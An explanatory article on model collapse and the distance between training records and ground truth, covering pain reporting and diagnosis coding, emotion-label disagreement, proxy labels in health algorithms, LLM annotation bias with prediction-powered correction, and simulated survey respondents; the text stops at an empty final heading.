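# Model collapse and the risk of training AI on synthetic and secondhand data

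## Ground truth and the steps between an event and a training record

Model collapse is the degradation of artificial intelligence (AI) models that train on data from earlier AI models. Over several rounds of training, a model tends to lose the rare cases first. Later, its output can narrow to a few patterns or turn into nonsense. Researchers named the effect in 2023, when chatbots had begun to fill the web with text that future models would probably train on. Researchers still disagree about how likely it is outside the laboratory, and the literature contains at least eight definitions.

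Model collapse is part of an older and wider problem. AI models mostly learn from records of the world, and a record can be wrong even when no AI was involved, as when a doctor misjudges a patient's pain or a clerk picks the nearest category on a form. Training on a model's output adds another step between the event and the training record, where there were often many already.

### How a model learns from examples

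A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other data resembling its training examples. Statisticians treat the examples as draws from a *distribution*, which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probabilities of the tokens that came next in the training text. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

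This training procedure does not check the records against the events they describe. If nine in ten accounts of an event contain the same mistake, a model that has learned its training data perfectly will repeat the mistake about nine times in ten.

Developers test how well a model has learned by measuring its average error, the *test loss*, on real data held back from training. For a language model, the usual error on one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The error is 0 if the model was certain of the right token, 0.69 if it gave that token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. *Perplexity* is the number *e* raised to the average loss, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 34 is about as uncertain as someone guessing among 34 equally likely tokens. In *AI models collapse when trained on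 recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) measured the perplexity of a small language model from Meta on a collection of Wikipedia text. Perplexity fell from 115 before they trained the model on that collection to 34 afterwards, which corresponds to a fall in loss from about 4.7 to 3.5.

The *tail* of a distribution is its rare cases, such as uncommon diseases or seldom-used words. A sample can miss them entirely. If one patient in 10,000 has a certain symptom, a random set of 10,000 records contains one such patient on average, but the chance that it contains none is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) showed for simple word distributions that when models train on one another's output in succession, the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often it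 occurred in the original text. Test loss is a poor way to detect damage to the tail because it is an average, so a model can get much worse on rare cases while its loss hardly changes.

Developers train large language models in stages that use data differently. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. It gains most of its knowledge at this stage, and unlabelled AI text can enter the data unnoticed. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, chosen set, such as medical notes or sample answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers; a person, another model or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Because the text in this last stage is largely the model's own, its connection to the world depends on how it is scored. That connection is strong when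 a program checks a calculation and weak when a person rewards a confident tone.

### Ground truth and the kinds of data

*Ground truth* is the fact, event or experience that a training record is supposed to represent. By 1972, NASA was using the phrase in remote sensing for data about materials on the earth's surface that help scientists calibrate their instruments. Machine-learning engineers often use it more loosely, for whatever label a dataset contains, which hides the difference between the label and what it is supposed to represent. For example, a patient whose record is labeled "no pain" may still be in pain.

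*First-hand data* come from the person who had the experience or from direct measurement of the event. *Interpreted data* are readings of an observation, such as a diagnosis or a label marking a review as angry. *Third-party data* come from someone other than the person they describe. *Synthetic data* come from a model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) also uses "synthetic" in this sense and excludes the output of physics-based simulations.

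The categories overlap. The *Patient-Focused Drug Development Glossary* from the FDA, the US medicines regulator, distinguishes reports by who makes them. A patient-reported outcome comes straight from the patient, though an interviewer may write it down if they record only the patient's response. A clinician's report is third-party and usually interpreted as well, since most such measures involve judgement. A report from a parent or carer is third-party but, by the FDA's definition, free of medical interpretation. Even that distinction is hard to maintain. One of the FDA's own examples is a report of wincing "thought to be the result of pain", which already includes an interpretation. The definitions are clear that only the patient's own report can measure how severe a pain is.

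First-hand data can also contain interpretation. Someone who writes "my migraine is back" is both reporting a pain and diagnosing it. A diagnosis drafted by a chatbot is synthetic, interpreted and third-party.

### One patient's pain, from bed to training set

A hypothetical case shows how the steps accumulate. A 52-year-old woman has type 1 diabetes. Most nights, a burning pain in both feet wakes her at 3 a.m. She would rate the pain 8 out of 10 at its worst.

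A patient's pain has eased by the time she reaches a hospital, and she tells the doctor it is a 6. In *How and Why Patient Concerns Influence Pain Reporting*, a study of people's accounts of using pain scales, some participants gave lower numbers because the pain had faded before the appointment, and others because they believed they tolerated pain better than most. One assumed that the doctor knew more about the pain than they did. So some information about the patient's pain is lost before the doctor records anything.

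The hospital admits her. The doctor writes, "Diabetic, on insulin. Moderate foot pain. Probable diabetic neuropathy," meaning nerve damage. The note omits the burning, the hour and the number, but it adds a likely cause, which is valuable and which the patient could not have supplied. Its effect on severity is easier to see across many patients. *Pain Assessment in the Emergency Department* compared physicians' ratings with the self-reported scores of 279 patients and found that for each extra point patients reported, the physicians' rating rose by only 0.3. If two patients' own scores differed by four points, physicians would rate them, on average, about 1.2 points apart.

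After the patient goes home, a medical coder reads her chart and translates it into diagnosis codes. The US code set has contained 74,879 codes since October 2026, according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*, but none can record that a burning sensation wakes her at three. Her doctor never wrote down which type of diabetes she has. When the type is missing, CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) set type 2 as the default, even if the chart shows that the patient uses insulin. The coder follows this rule correctly and records the wrong type.

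Coding also removes the word "probable". RACmonitor's *Don't be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses*, an article in the hospital-billing press, quotes the inpatient rule that if the doctor still calls a diagnosis "probable" at discharge, the coder treats it "as if it existed". This rule does not apply to outpatients, so the same sentence from the same doctor would have led to a different record if the hospital had not admitted the patient.

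Coders record diagnoses for billing, not to describe the patient's condition. Medicare, the US public insurance programme, has based hospital payments partly on diagnosis codes since 1983, according to *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software*. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* warns that coders usually enter the codes after discharge, without the time of the diagnosis, and that a code may stand for a condition the doctors only considered.

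How often the codes are wrong depends heavily on the condition and the place. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* reports that the codes identified from 36% to 94% of true heart attacks, depending on the study. In *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes*, Tran, Tham and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers check the codes from 300 visits to four Tasmanian emergency departments, where clinicians choose the codes themselves. For the 208 visits on which the reviewers agreed, they judged 66.8% of the codes correct, 4.3% clearly incorrect, and 15.9% too general to be much use for research. These figures exclude the other 92 visits, which were presumably harder to judge. The reviewers also couldn't compare the codes with the truth because, as Tran and colleagues note, in most cases there is no established standard for what the correct diagnosis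 is.

Next, a language model summarises the file: "52-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and diabetic neuropathy; moderate foot pain." The summary reads well, but the model has taken the diabetes type from the code, since nothing in the note contradicts it, and may also have added a typical symptom that she never mentioned. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) compares such errors to those of a photocopier. In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied a floor plan with rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and on the copy all three rooms measured 14.13. To save space, the copier's software had stored one label for three patches that looked alike. Blurred numbers would have warned the workers, but these were perfectly legible. The analogy is limited because a hospital can ask a language model to quote its source or flag a gap, which nobody could ask of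 the copier.

Finally, a new model trains on her summary along with a million others. Its developers may well test it on summaries from the same hospital that they kept out of training. If so, "type 2" counts as the right answer for this patient, and the model scores better by repeating the mistake. A low test loss is evidence that the model is accurate about the world only to the extent that the test data are accurate.

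### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Suppose each doctor's rating of a patient's pain equals the true level, plus a fixed bias *b*, plus a random scatter around zero. The scatter is *random error*. If its typical size is σ and the errors are independent, averaging *n* ratings shrinks it to σ/√*n*. With a scatter of 2 points, averaging 10,000 ratings leaves an uncertainty of 0.02 points. The bias is *systematic error*, and averaging does not reduce it. If doctors rate pain one point too low, the average of 10,000 ratings will still be about one point too low.

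Unlike a coder's random typing slips, the type 2 default produces systematic errors, because it can record type 1 patients as type 2 but never the reverse. Most people with diabetes have type 2, so the rule is usually right and the overall error rate stays low, but every error misclassifies someone in the smaller group. Human record-keeping can therefore underrepresent less common cases before any model is involved.

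Random error can also do harm, because it averages out only over many independent records, and rare cases supply few. Copied records aren't independent. If a model misreads one note and a thousand documents repeat the misreading, the random error becomes a bias that averaging can't remove. Much the same happens when a model trains on a limited sample and then generates its successor's training data, because the gaps that arose by chance in the first sample are built into the second.

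*Distance from ground truth* is a rough count of the steps between an event and its training record at which information can be lost or changed. The woman's own answer on a questionnaire would be at distance one. The summary is at distance four, after her report, the note, the code and the model's condensation. This is not an established metric. There are no agreed rules for what makes a step, and a careless step counts the same as a careful one. The distance also depends on which fact the record is for. Her own words are the closest record of the pain, but the doctor's examination may be closer to the nerve damage. Whether greater distance makes a model worse is an empirical question.

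### How the worry got its name

Chiang's essay appeared in *The New Yorker* in February 2023. He wrote that an image gets worse each time it is saved in a lossy format, and he predicted that OpenAI would try to keep the output of language models out of the training data for GPT-4, its next model. He said he would drop the comparison if models started to produce text good enough to train their successors. The same month, Martínez, Watson and colleagues (2023) asked in *Combining Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Internet* whether generative AI and a web full of its output would evolve or degrade.

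The name "model collapse" came a few months later, in a preprint by Shumailov and colleagues. One of them, the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson, wrote in June on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that they had first called the effect "model dementia" but changed the name after a colleague whose father had suffered from dementia objected. They asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, for a new title and chose *The Curse of Recursion* from its five suggestions. The newsletter Import AI (2023) covered the preprint that month under the headline "Synthetic data makes models stupid".

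In July 2023 Alemohammad and colleagues, most of them at Rice University, released their own preprint, on image generators. They called the condition Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, after mad cow disease. Richard Baraniuk, the group's senior member, still preferred that name in 2024, as Rice University's *Breaking MAD* shows. Their warning was conditional from the start, because quality and diversity held up when every generation included enough fresh real data. In 2024 *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* objected that most earlier studies had assumed that new data replace the old, when it is more plausible that data accumulate in practice. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), which reviews the dispute and studies models that learn from one another, calls keeping some of the human data a "simple mitigation strategy".

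*Nature* published the paper by Shumailov and colleagues on 24 July 2024, and "model collapse" became the common name for the effect it describes. In the preprint, as Import AI quoted it in 2023, the central claim was that the use of model-generated content in training causes irreversible defects. The *Nature* version narrowed this to the "indiscriminate use" of such content.

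## Labels that record someone else's experience

Emotion labels, like doctors' ratings of pain, often record one person's interpretation of what another person felt. To build a dataset for recognising emotions in text, researchers typically gather posts, pay a few strangers to read each one, and keep the label most of them choose. Even if the strangers work carefully and agree, the person who wrote the post may have felt something else.

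*Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) separates four things an emotion label can record: the emotion an author felt, the emotion the author expressed, the emotion a reader attributes to the author, and the emotion the reader feels in response. For example, a passenger who is furious about a cancelled flight may write a polite complaint, which a reader takes for mild annoyance and finds funny. According to the paper, most emotion datasets aim to capture what the author expressed, but many rely on readers to identify it because authors' own labels take more time and money to collect.

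Readers' labels are sometimes the right ones to use. If a forum wants to know whether people will find a post threatening, readers' reactions are the ground truth and the author's intentions hardly matter. But it is a mistake to train a model on readers' impressions and then use it to infer what authors feel, as the developers of a therapy chatbot might.

### What agreement among annotators measures

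Researchers usually have several annotators label the same items and report how well they agree. High agreement is evidence that the annotators apply the labels consistently, with little random error. The labels could still be wrong, because a bias that all the annotators share produces no disagreement.

Raw percentages are misleading when one label is very common. Suppose two annotators each mark 90% of customer messages "neutral" and 10% "annoyed", choosing at random without reading anything. They will still agree on 82% of the messages (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this:

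α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. If the two annotators start reading the messages and disagree on 15% of them, against the 18% expected by chance, alpha is 1 − 15/18, or about 0.17, even though they agree 85% of the time. When a message can carry several labels, a partial match can count as partial disagreement, so that "annoyance" against "annoyance and disappointment" counts as half a disagreement.

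*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) measured how well outside annotators agreed with one another, and with the customers themselves, about customers' emotions in customer-service chats. Each of the 179 Dutch-speaking participants played a customer in 12 written conversations with what they had been told was a chatbot. A student actually typed the replies and tried to steer the customer towards a good, neutral or bad mood. Afterwards the participants labelled the emotions in their own messages from the first conversation. Three outside annotators also labelled one conversation per participant, 838 messages in all. Alpha was 0.61 among the annotators and averaged 0.21 between the annotators and the participants. This means the annotators disagreed with one another 39% as much as chance would predict, and with the participants 79% as much.

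Gratitude is the clearest example. The outsiders agreed almost perfectly on which messages expressed it, with an alpha of 0.96, probably because the words "thank you" are easy to spot. But people also write "thank you" out of habit. Of the messages that the customer or the outsiders labelled as grateful, only 28% got that label from both, and 56% got it from the outsiders alone. Fear, relief and admiration showed the opposite pattern, with only the customer reporting the emotion in more than 70% of cases.

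Misread feelings probably don't fully explain the low figure. Only the outside annotators had training, so they may have agreed with each other partly because they had learned the same definitions. They often marked "desire" where the customer had not, and someone who asks for a refund may not think of wanting one as an emotion. The customers also didn't label their first conversation until they had finished eleven more, after about an hour and a half of chatting. They were acting out scenarios the researchers had written, so it's unclear how much emotion they felt.

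### Can readers recover what an author meant?

For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recruited 123 social media users in the United States, who submitted screenshots of 729 posts they had written for their own reasons in the past year. For each post, the author ticked every emotion they believed it expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people labelled the post from the same list. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the author on at least two of these. Five language models did the same task: two versions of GPT-4, two of Gemini 1.5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current ones would do.

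Li and colleagues took the majority vote of each group and scored it against the author's labels. *Precision* is the share of a group's labels that the author had chosen, and *recall* is the share of the author's labels that the group found. The *F1 score* combines the two and has a maximum of 1. Averaged across the emotions, F1 was 0.28 for annotators unlike the author, 0.32 for annotators like the author, and 0.40 for the models. Precision was about the same for all three groups, so the models' advantage came from recall. They found half of the authors' labels, while the two human groups found 24% and 29%.

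Some of these errors are near misses, such as "joy" for "excitement". To see how many, Li and colleagues merged the 28 categories into seven broad ones. The models' F1 rose to 0.54 and the human groups' to 0.45 and 0.47, but readers still chose a quite different emotion in many cases.

The models also agreed with one another more often than the human annotators did. On average across emotions, all five models gave the same yes-or-no answer for 84% of posts, while the annotators were unanimous for 70%. But the models shared at least one bias. The people who wrote the posts described 6.3% of them as neutral, while the models' majority vote labeled only 0.1% neutral. A developer who judged the labels only by how well the models agreed would have missed this bias.

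Readers did best when the author named the emotion, with words such as "happy" or "thank you". They did badly on posts with few verbal cues, such as one whose author introduced a pet dove called Toki and ticked love, excitement and optimism. Many of the other failures were comments from Reddit discussions, where annotators could not see the conversation the author was replying to. Better data collection might fix that. A third group of failures, on posts that contained emotional language but whose authors had ticked "neutral", is harder to fix.

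The people who wrote the posts in this study reported what their posts expressed, which may differ from what they had felt. Readers would presumably find it even harder to tell what the writers had felt, since they have only the post.

*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) examines how these errors carry over into trained models. The researchers trained models on ratings from a collection of more than 150,000 podcast clips, which outside listeners had rated for *valence* (how negative or positive the speaker seemed) and *activation* (how calm or excited). They then tested the models on other recordings, rated by both listeners and the speakers themselves. Their measure is 1 when predictions match the ratings exactly and about 0 when the two are unrelated. On a set of unscripted monologues, the audio model scored 0.48 for activation against the listeners'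 ratings and 0.03 against the speakers' own. For valence, the best text model fell from 0.64 to 0.31. A developer who tested only against listeners' ratings, as is usual, would have missed that the audio model's activation predictions were almost unrelated to how excited the speakers said they felt.

On a second set of recordings, of acted conversations, the audio model's activation score fell only from 0.61 to 0.53. El-Tawil and colleagues think this is probably because of when the speakers rated themselves. The monologue speakers did so straight after talking, while the actors first watched themselves on video. Someone watching their own recording is partly in the position of an outside observer, so the smaller gap may not mean the model was any closer to what the actors had felt at the time.

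Valence was much easier to predict when speakers talked about things that mattered to them. On the most personally significant monologues, one language model scored 0.8 against the speakers' own ratings, and on the least significant ones scores were near zero. However, the same model had rated how significant each monologue was, and the researchers checked a tenth of those ratings for obvious errors.

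First-hand labels did not always improve the models either. When El-Tawil and colleagues further trained the audio model on the actors' self-reports, its valence score on the monologues fell from 0.26 to 0.04. They suggest that what the model learned from acted speech did not carry over to natural speech.

### Health spending as a stand-in for health

A *proxy label* is a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters. Unlike an annotator's guess, it may be a perfectly accurate record of what it measures. The best-known example is health spending.

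In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes of extra care. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to about 200 million people a year. The software used a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs for the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for its programme if their predicted costs were above the 97th percentile.

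The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients and found that the software was badly biased when judged by health. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The software looked fair when judged by costs, since Black patients at the median risk score went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995.

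The two results are compatible because the health system spent, on average, $1,801 less per year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the causes, predicting costs more accurately would not have removed the bias.

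To estimate the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

At the same risk score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes as measured by a blood test. These direct measurements support the result from the count of chronic conditions, which is itself a proxy. The count comes from diagnosis codes, and people who see doctors less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed.

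Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in their label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. There was a modest trade-off. The highest-risk patients chosen by the total-cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs and 10.5% of chronic conditions, while those chosen by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of costs and 14.8% of conditions.

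The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### Knee pain and the radiologist's grade

An expert's judgement can be a proxy, just as an administrative figure such as health spending can. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a scale that dates from 1957. Black patients tend to report more pain than other patients with the same grade, and some researchers had concluded that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress.

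Jure Leskovec and colleagues at Stanford, Harvard, Chicago and Berkeley tested this idea in a 2021 study (described for a general audience by Stanford HAI). They trained a neural network on knee X-rays, using patients' own pain scores as labels instead of radiologists' grades. Then they measured how much of the racial gap in pain each measure of severity could account for. If severe arthritis explained the whole gap, Black patients would report no more pain than other patients whose knees were in the same condition.

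The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's predictions for 43%. These estimates are not very precise. The 95% confidence interval for the radiologists' figure runs from 3% to 16%, and the network's predictions could plausibly account for about 3 to 12 times as much of the gap as the grades do. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education.

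The network had only the X-rays, so it must have found something in them that the standard grade leaves out. That matters for treatment, because doctors consider the severity of the arthritis when deciding who should have a knee replacement. More than half of the gap remains unexplained, and stress may still explain some of it.

Who was in the training data also mattered. When the researchers removed all the Black patients, or all the patients with lower incomes or less education, the network did worse than when they removed the same number of other patients. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* compares the knee study with the spending study and notes that the knee study was new in building an algorithm to reduce a disparity. In both studies, the researchers replaced the usual label with one closer to what they wanted to measure.

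### Diagnosing strangers from their posts

Clinical diagnoses are expensive to collect, so many researchers who wanted to detect mental illness from social media relied instead on public behaviour that seemed to indicate a diagnosis. *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) tested three of these signals for schizophrenia.

The first shortcut was to count anyone who followed a schizophrenia support organisation on Twitter as having the illness. The second was to count people who had written that they had a diagnosis. For the third, two psychiatrists read such statements along with the surrounding posts and kept the people who seemed genuine. For each shortcut, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish these users from similar Twitter users. They trained a fourth classifier on people with a clinical diagnosis,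 then tested all four on 20 other diagnosed patients and 9 healthy volunteers.

Each score below is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen person with the label above a randomly chosen person without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Who counted as having schizophrenia in training | Number of people | Score on data of the same kind | Score on diagnosed patients and healthy volunteers |
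|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of a support organisation | 861 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| People who stated a diagnosis | 412 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| People whose statement psychiatrists judged genuine | 153 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Patients with a clinical diagnosis | 68 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The classifier that scored best on its own kind of data did worst on real patients, recognising only 2 of the 20. A support organisation's followers include carers, clinicians and charities as well as patients. The classifier had learned to pick out people who discuss mental health, based on terms such as "stigma" and "mental health". It also treated swearing as a sign that someone was healthy, so it missed a patient who swore a lot.

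The test was small and not entirely fair. A classifier that called everyone a patient would have been right about 69% of the time, more often than any of the three shortcut classifiers. With 29 people, the difference between 0.38 and 0.51 could easily be chance. The site also changed, since 99% of the posts in the patient dataset came from Facebook and the shortcut classifiers had trained only on Twitter. Ernala and colleagues checked that the language on the two sites was similar before combining them, but some of the drop may still be due to the change of site. Even so, a fall from 0.95 to 0.20 is a strong reason not to validate a proxy label on more of the same proxy.

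### When the person is wrong

People misreport their own states too. They forget, as the customers in the chat study may have done by the time they labelled their messages. They also interpret questions differently. One author might tick "neutral" to mean they felt nothing, and another to mean they were not trying to express anything. They can also be careless. Li and colleagues paid their participants $2.50 for 10 to 15 minutes' work, and on review judged that 9.2% of the authors' labels had no reasonable basis in the post. They kept these labels in the analysis. Removing them would have made the annotators look more accurate by excluding cases where a reader failed to see the author's emotion, which the study was trying to measure.

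Unreliable self-reports limit how well anyone can appear to read another person. Suppose people answer the same question twice while their true state stays the same, and the two sets of answers have a correlation of only 0.6. Even an observer who knew everyone's true state would then have a correlation of at most √0.6, or about 0.77, with a single set of answers. Li and colleagues and Labat and colleagues collected each self-report only once, so it's hard to say how much of the disagreement they found came from errors in the writers' self-reports and how much from readers' misjudgments. But self-reports can't be all noise, because the network in the knee study learned to predict patients' reports from X-rays, and it could not have learned to predict random mistakes.

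For some facts, such as a diagnosis, an expert's judgment can be more accurate than the person's own. In Ernala and colleagues' study, psychiatrists narrowed a group of 635 people who had said on Twitter that they were diagnosed with schizophrenia to 153. The most successful classifier was trained on diagnoses from structured clinical interviews. These diagnoses are third-party, interpreted data, but the interviews still depend heavily on what patients say about their symptoms.

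A person's own report is usually the best available evidence of how they feel. Even a small sample of these reports can reveal the bias in a much larger set of third-party labels and help developers correct it.

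## Language models as annotators and as survey respondents

Language models now do much of the labelling that researchers once gave to students, experts or crowdworkers. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, reviewed 93 papers on using language models to label text for social science and found the practice recommended in 85, at least under certain conditions. A model's label is both synthetic and interpreted data. Some researchers and polling firms go further and have models answer survey questions in place of people.

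### How accurate labels can lead to a wrong conclusion

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether teenagers express distress online more often than adults, and the true rate is 20% of posts in both groups. The model labelling the posts mistakes teenage exaggeration ("this homework is killing me") for distress and misses distress that adults understate. It finds distress in 25% of the teenagers' posts and 15% of the adults'. If the groups are the same size, its overall figure is 20%, which is correct, but the researcher would still report a ten-point gap that doesn't exist. Labelling more posts with the same model would only make the gap look more certain.

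According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), a regression on a model's labels is unbiased only if the model's errors average out to zero within every combination of the characteristics under study, such as age. Formally, E[*e* | *X*] = 0, where *e* is the model's label minus the true one and *X* is the set of characteristics. A high accuracy score does not guarantee this. Leading models also disagree about many labels, so two researchers using different models on the same data can get biases of different sizes, or in opposite directions.

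*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023) compared how models and experts labeled statements by parents, some of them refugees. The models' errors varied with whether the parent was a refugee and whether the eldest child was a boy. ChatGPT's labels suggested that parents were more likely to have low educational ambitions for sons, but the experts' labels gave no evidence of this.

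Baumann and colleagues measured how often this happens by repeating 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The best models' labels led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest models' labels for about half. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology, and it was no lower on tasks where human annotators agreed closely.

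These models are now more than a year old, and "wrong" here means different from the result with human labels. Error rates came close to 70% for results near the usual threshold of statistical significance, but a second team of human annotators might well have changed those results too. These caveats apply less to deliberate misuse. By choosing among models and prompt wordings, a dishonest researcher could get a "significant" result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no effect.

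### Correcting model labels with a first-hand sample

Researchers can keep the cheap labels and still get an unbiased answer if they also collect a small set of trustworthy ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method for this. For an average, it is the same as an older technique from survey statistics:

corrected average = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x̃ᵢ*) + (1/*n*) Σ (*yⱼ* − *f*(*xⱼ*))

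The first term is the average of the model's labels *f* over a large set of *N* posts. The second is the average difference between the trusted labels *y* and the model's labels on a small set of *n* posts that have both.

Suppose a model finds distress in 30% of 10,000 posts. The researchers pick some of the posts at random and ask the people who wrote them. On this subset the model finds distress in 28% of posts, but the authors report it in only 20%. The model overcounts by 8 points, so the corrected estimate is

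0.30 + (0.20 − 0.28) = 0.22

The estimate is above the authors' own 20% because, by chance, the model flagged a slightly smaller share of posts in the subset (28%) than overall (30%). The correction has to target the quantity the researcher cares about. Correcting only the overall average would leave the false gap between teenagers and adults, whereas correcting each group separately would remove it. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give versions for medians and regression coefficients.

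The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(σ²(*f* − *y*)/*n* + σ²(*f*)/*N*)

where σ²(*f* − *y*) is the variance of the model's errors and σ²(*f*) is the variance of its labels. How much the method helps depends on how often the model and the authors disagree about individual posts, which the percentages alone do not reveal. Suppose the model wrongly flags 9% of posts and misses distress in 1%. The formula then gives these margins (it treats the labelled posts as a separate sample, which makes little difference here):

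| Posts labelled by their authors | Margin with the model's labels, corrected | Margin with the authors' labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±6.1 points | ±7.8 points |
| 500 | ±2.8 points | ±3.5 points |
| 2,000 | ±1.6 points | ±1.8 points |

The small number of human labels limits how precise the estimate can be. With 500 human labels, running the model on a million posts instead of 10,000 would narrow the margin only from 2.8 points to 2.7. A mediocre model can even widen the margin. If the model wrongly flagged 12% of posts and missed 4%, the percentages in the example would be the same, but the margin with 500 human labels would be ±3.6 points, slightly wider than without the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that avoids this by multiplying the model's labels by an adjustable weight λ. At λ = 1 it is the formula above, and at λ = 0 the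 model's labels have no effect. With a suitable λ, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human labels alone.

The subset must be random because the method assumes that the model makes the same errors, on average, in the labelled posts as in the rest. If the researchers instead wrote to all 10,000 authors and used whoever replied, people in distress might reply less often. The replies would then come mostly from people who were not in distress, whose posts the model had either correctly classified as calm or flagged by mistake. The correction would subtract too much, and collecting more such replies would not fix it.

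Posts can have different chances of selection. The related method in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) requires only that researchers know each document's chance of selection and that none is zero. They could sample one in five of the posts that the model flags and one in fifty of the others, then weight the results to match. Angelopoulos and colleagues also assume that the model did not learn from the labelled posts, because that would make it look more accurate than it is on other posts.

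The correction moves the estimate towards the judgement of whoever labelled the subset. If strangers label it, the result estimates how strangers would have labelled all 10,000 posts.

How well this works with few human labels is less settled. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) reports that with only 25 human labels, the method from *Using Imperfect Surrogates* produced confidence intervals that contained the right answer more than 86% of the time on each of 17 tasks. When Baumann and colleagues tested that method and a similar one, both reduced false positives to the expected rate but increased the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels and no model labels gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% for mixing human and model labels without a correction.

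### Why simulated respondents agree too much

Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that only about 0.5% to 2% of Americans will answer a pollster's calls and texts and complete an interview. Simulated respondents are fast and cheap. To create one, a researcher describes a person in a prompt and asks a model to answer as that person would.

In 2023, political scientists gave ChatGPT 3.5 the age, race, income, party and other characteristics of 7,530 respondents to a US election survey. They asked it to rate groups such as Democrats, Muslims and immigrants from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) as each person would. The average ratings were fairly close to the real ones, but the answers varied much less. The standard deviation of the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party was 16.1 points in the simulation and 31.4 among real respondents.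 The simulation also exaggerated how much the gap had grown since 2012. A researcher who used it to plan a survey about that growth would have recruited 33 people, but the real answers implied that nearly ten times as many were needed.

The simulated answers also misrepresented how people's characteristics related to their ratings. In the researchers' regressions, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly between the real and simulated data, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. The same prompt also produced different results in April and July, after OpenAI had updated the model.

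Newer models have the same problem with variance. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes 14,000 simulated respondents, each built from the characteristics of a real participant in the European Social Survey. These characteristics accounted for 19% of the variance in the real participants' answers to 15 attitude questions, so most of the disagreement was between people who shared the same characteristics. In the simulations, the variance they explained was 2.4 times as large with GPT-5-mini and 3.2 times as large with Gemini. Two women of the same age, education and religion may disagree about immigration, but a model given only those facts tends to assign both the answer it associates with people like them. This narrowing happens before any model trains on another's output.

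When language models simulate survey respondents, demographic groups look further apart than they are and people within a group look more alike. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports both effects in tests by the Pew Research Center, in which the simulated respondents made some answers look nearly universal. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) adds that the errors were especially common for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

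### Simulating particular people

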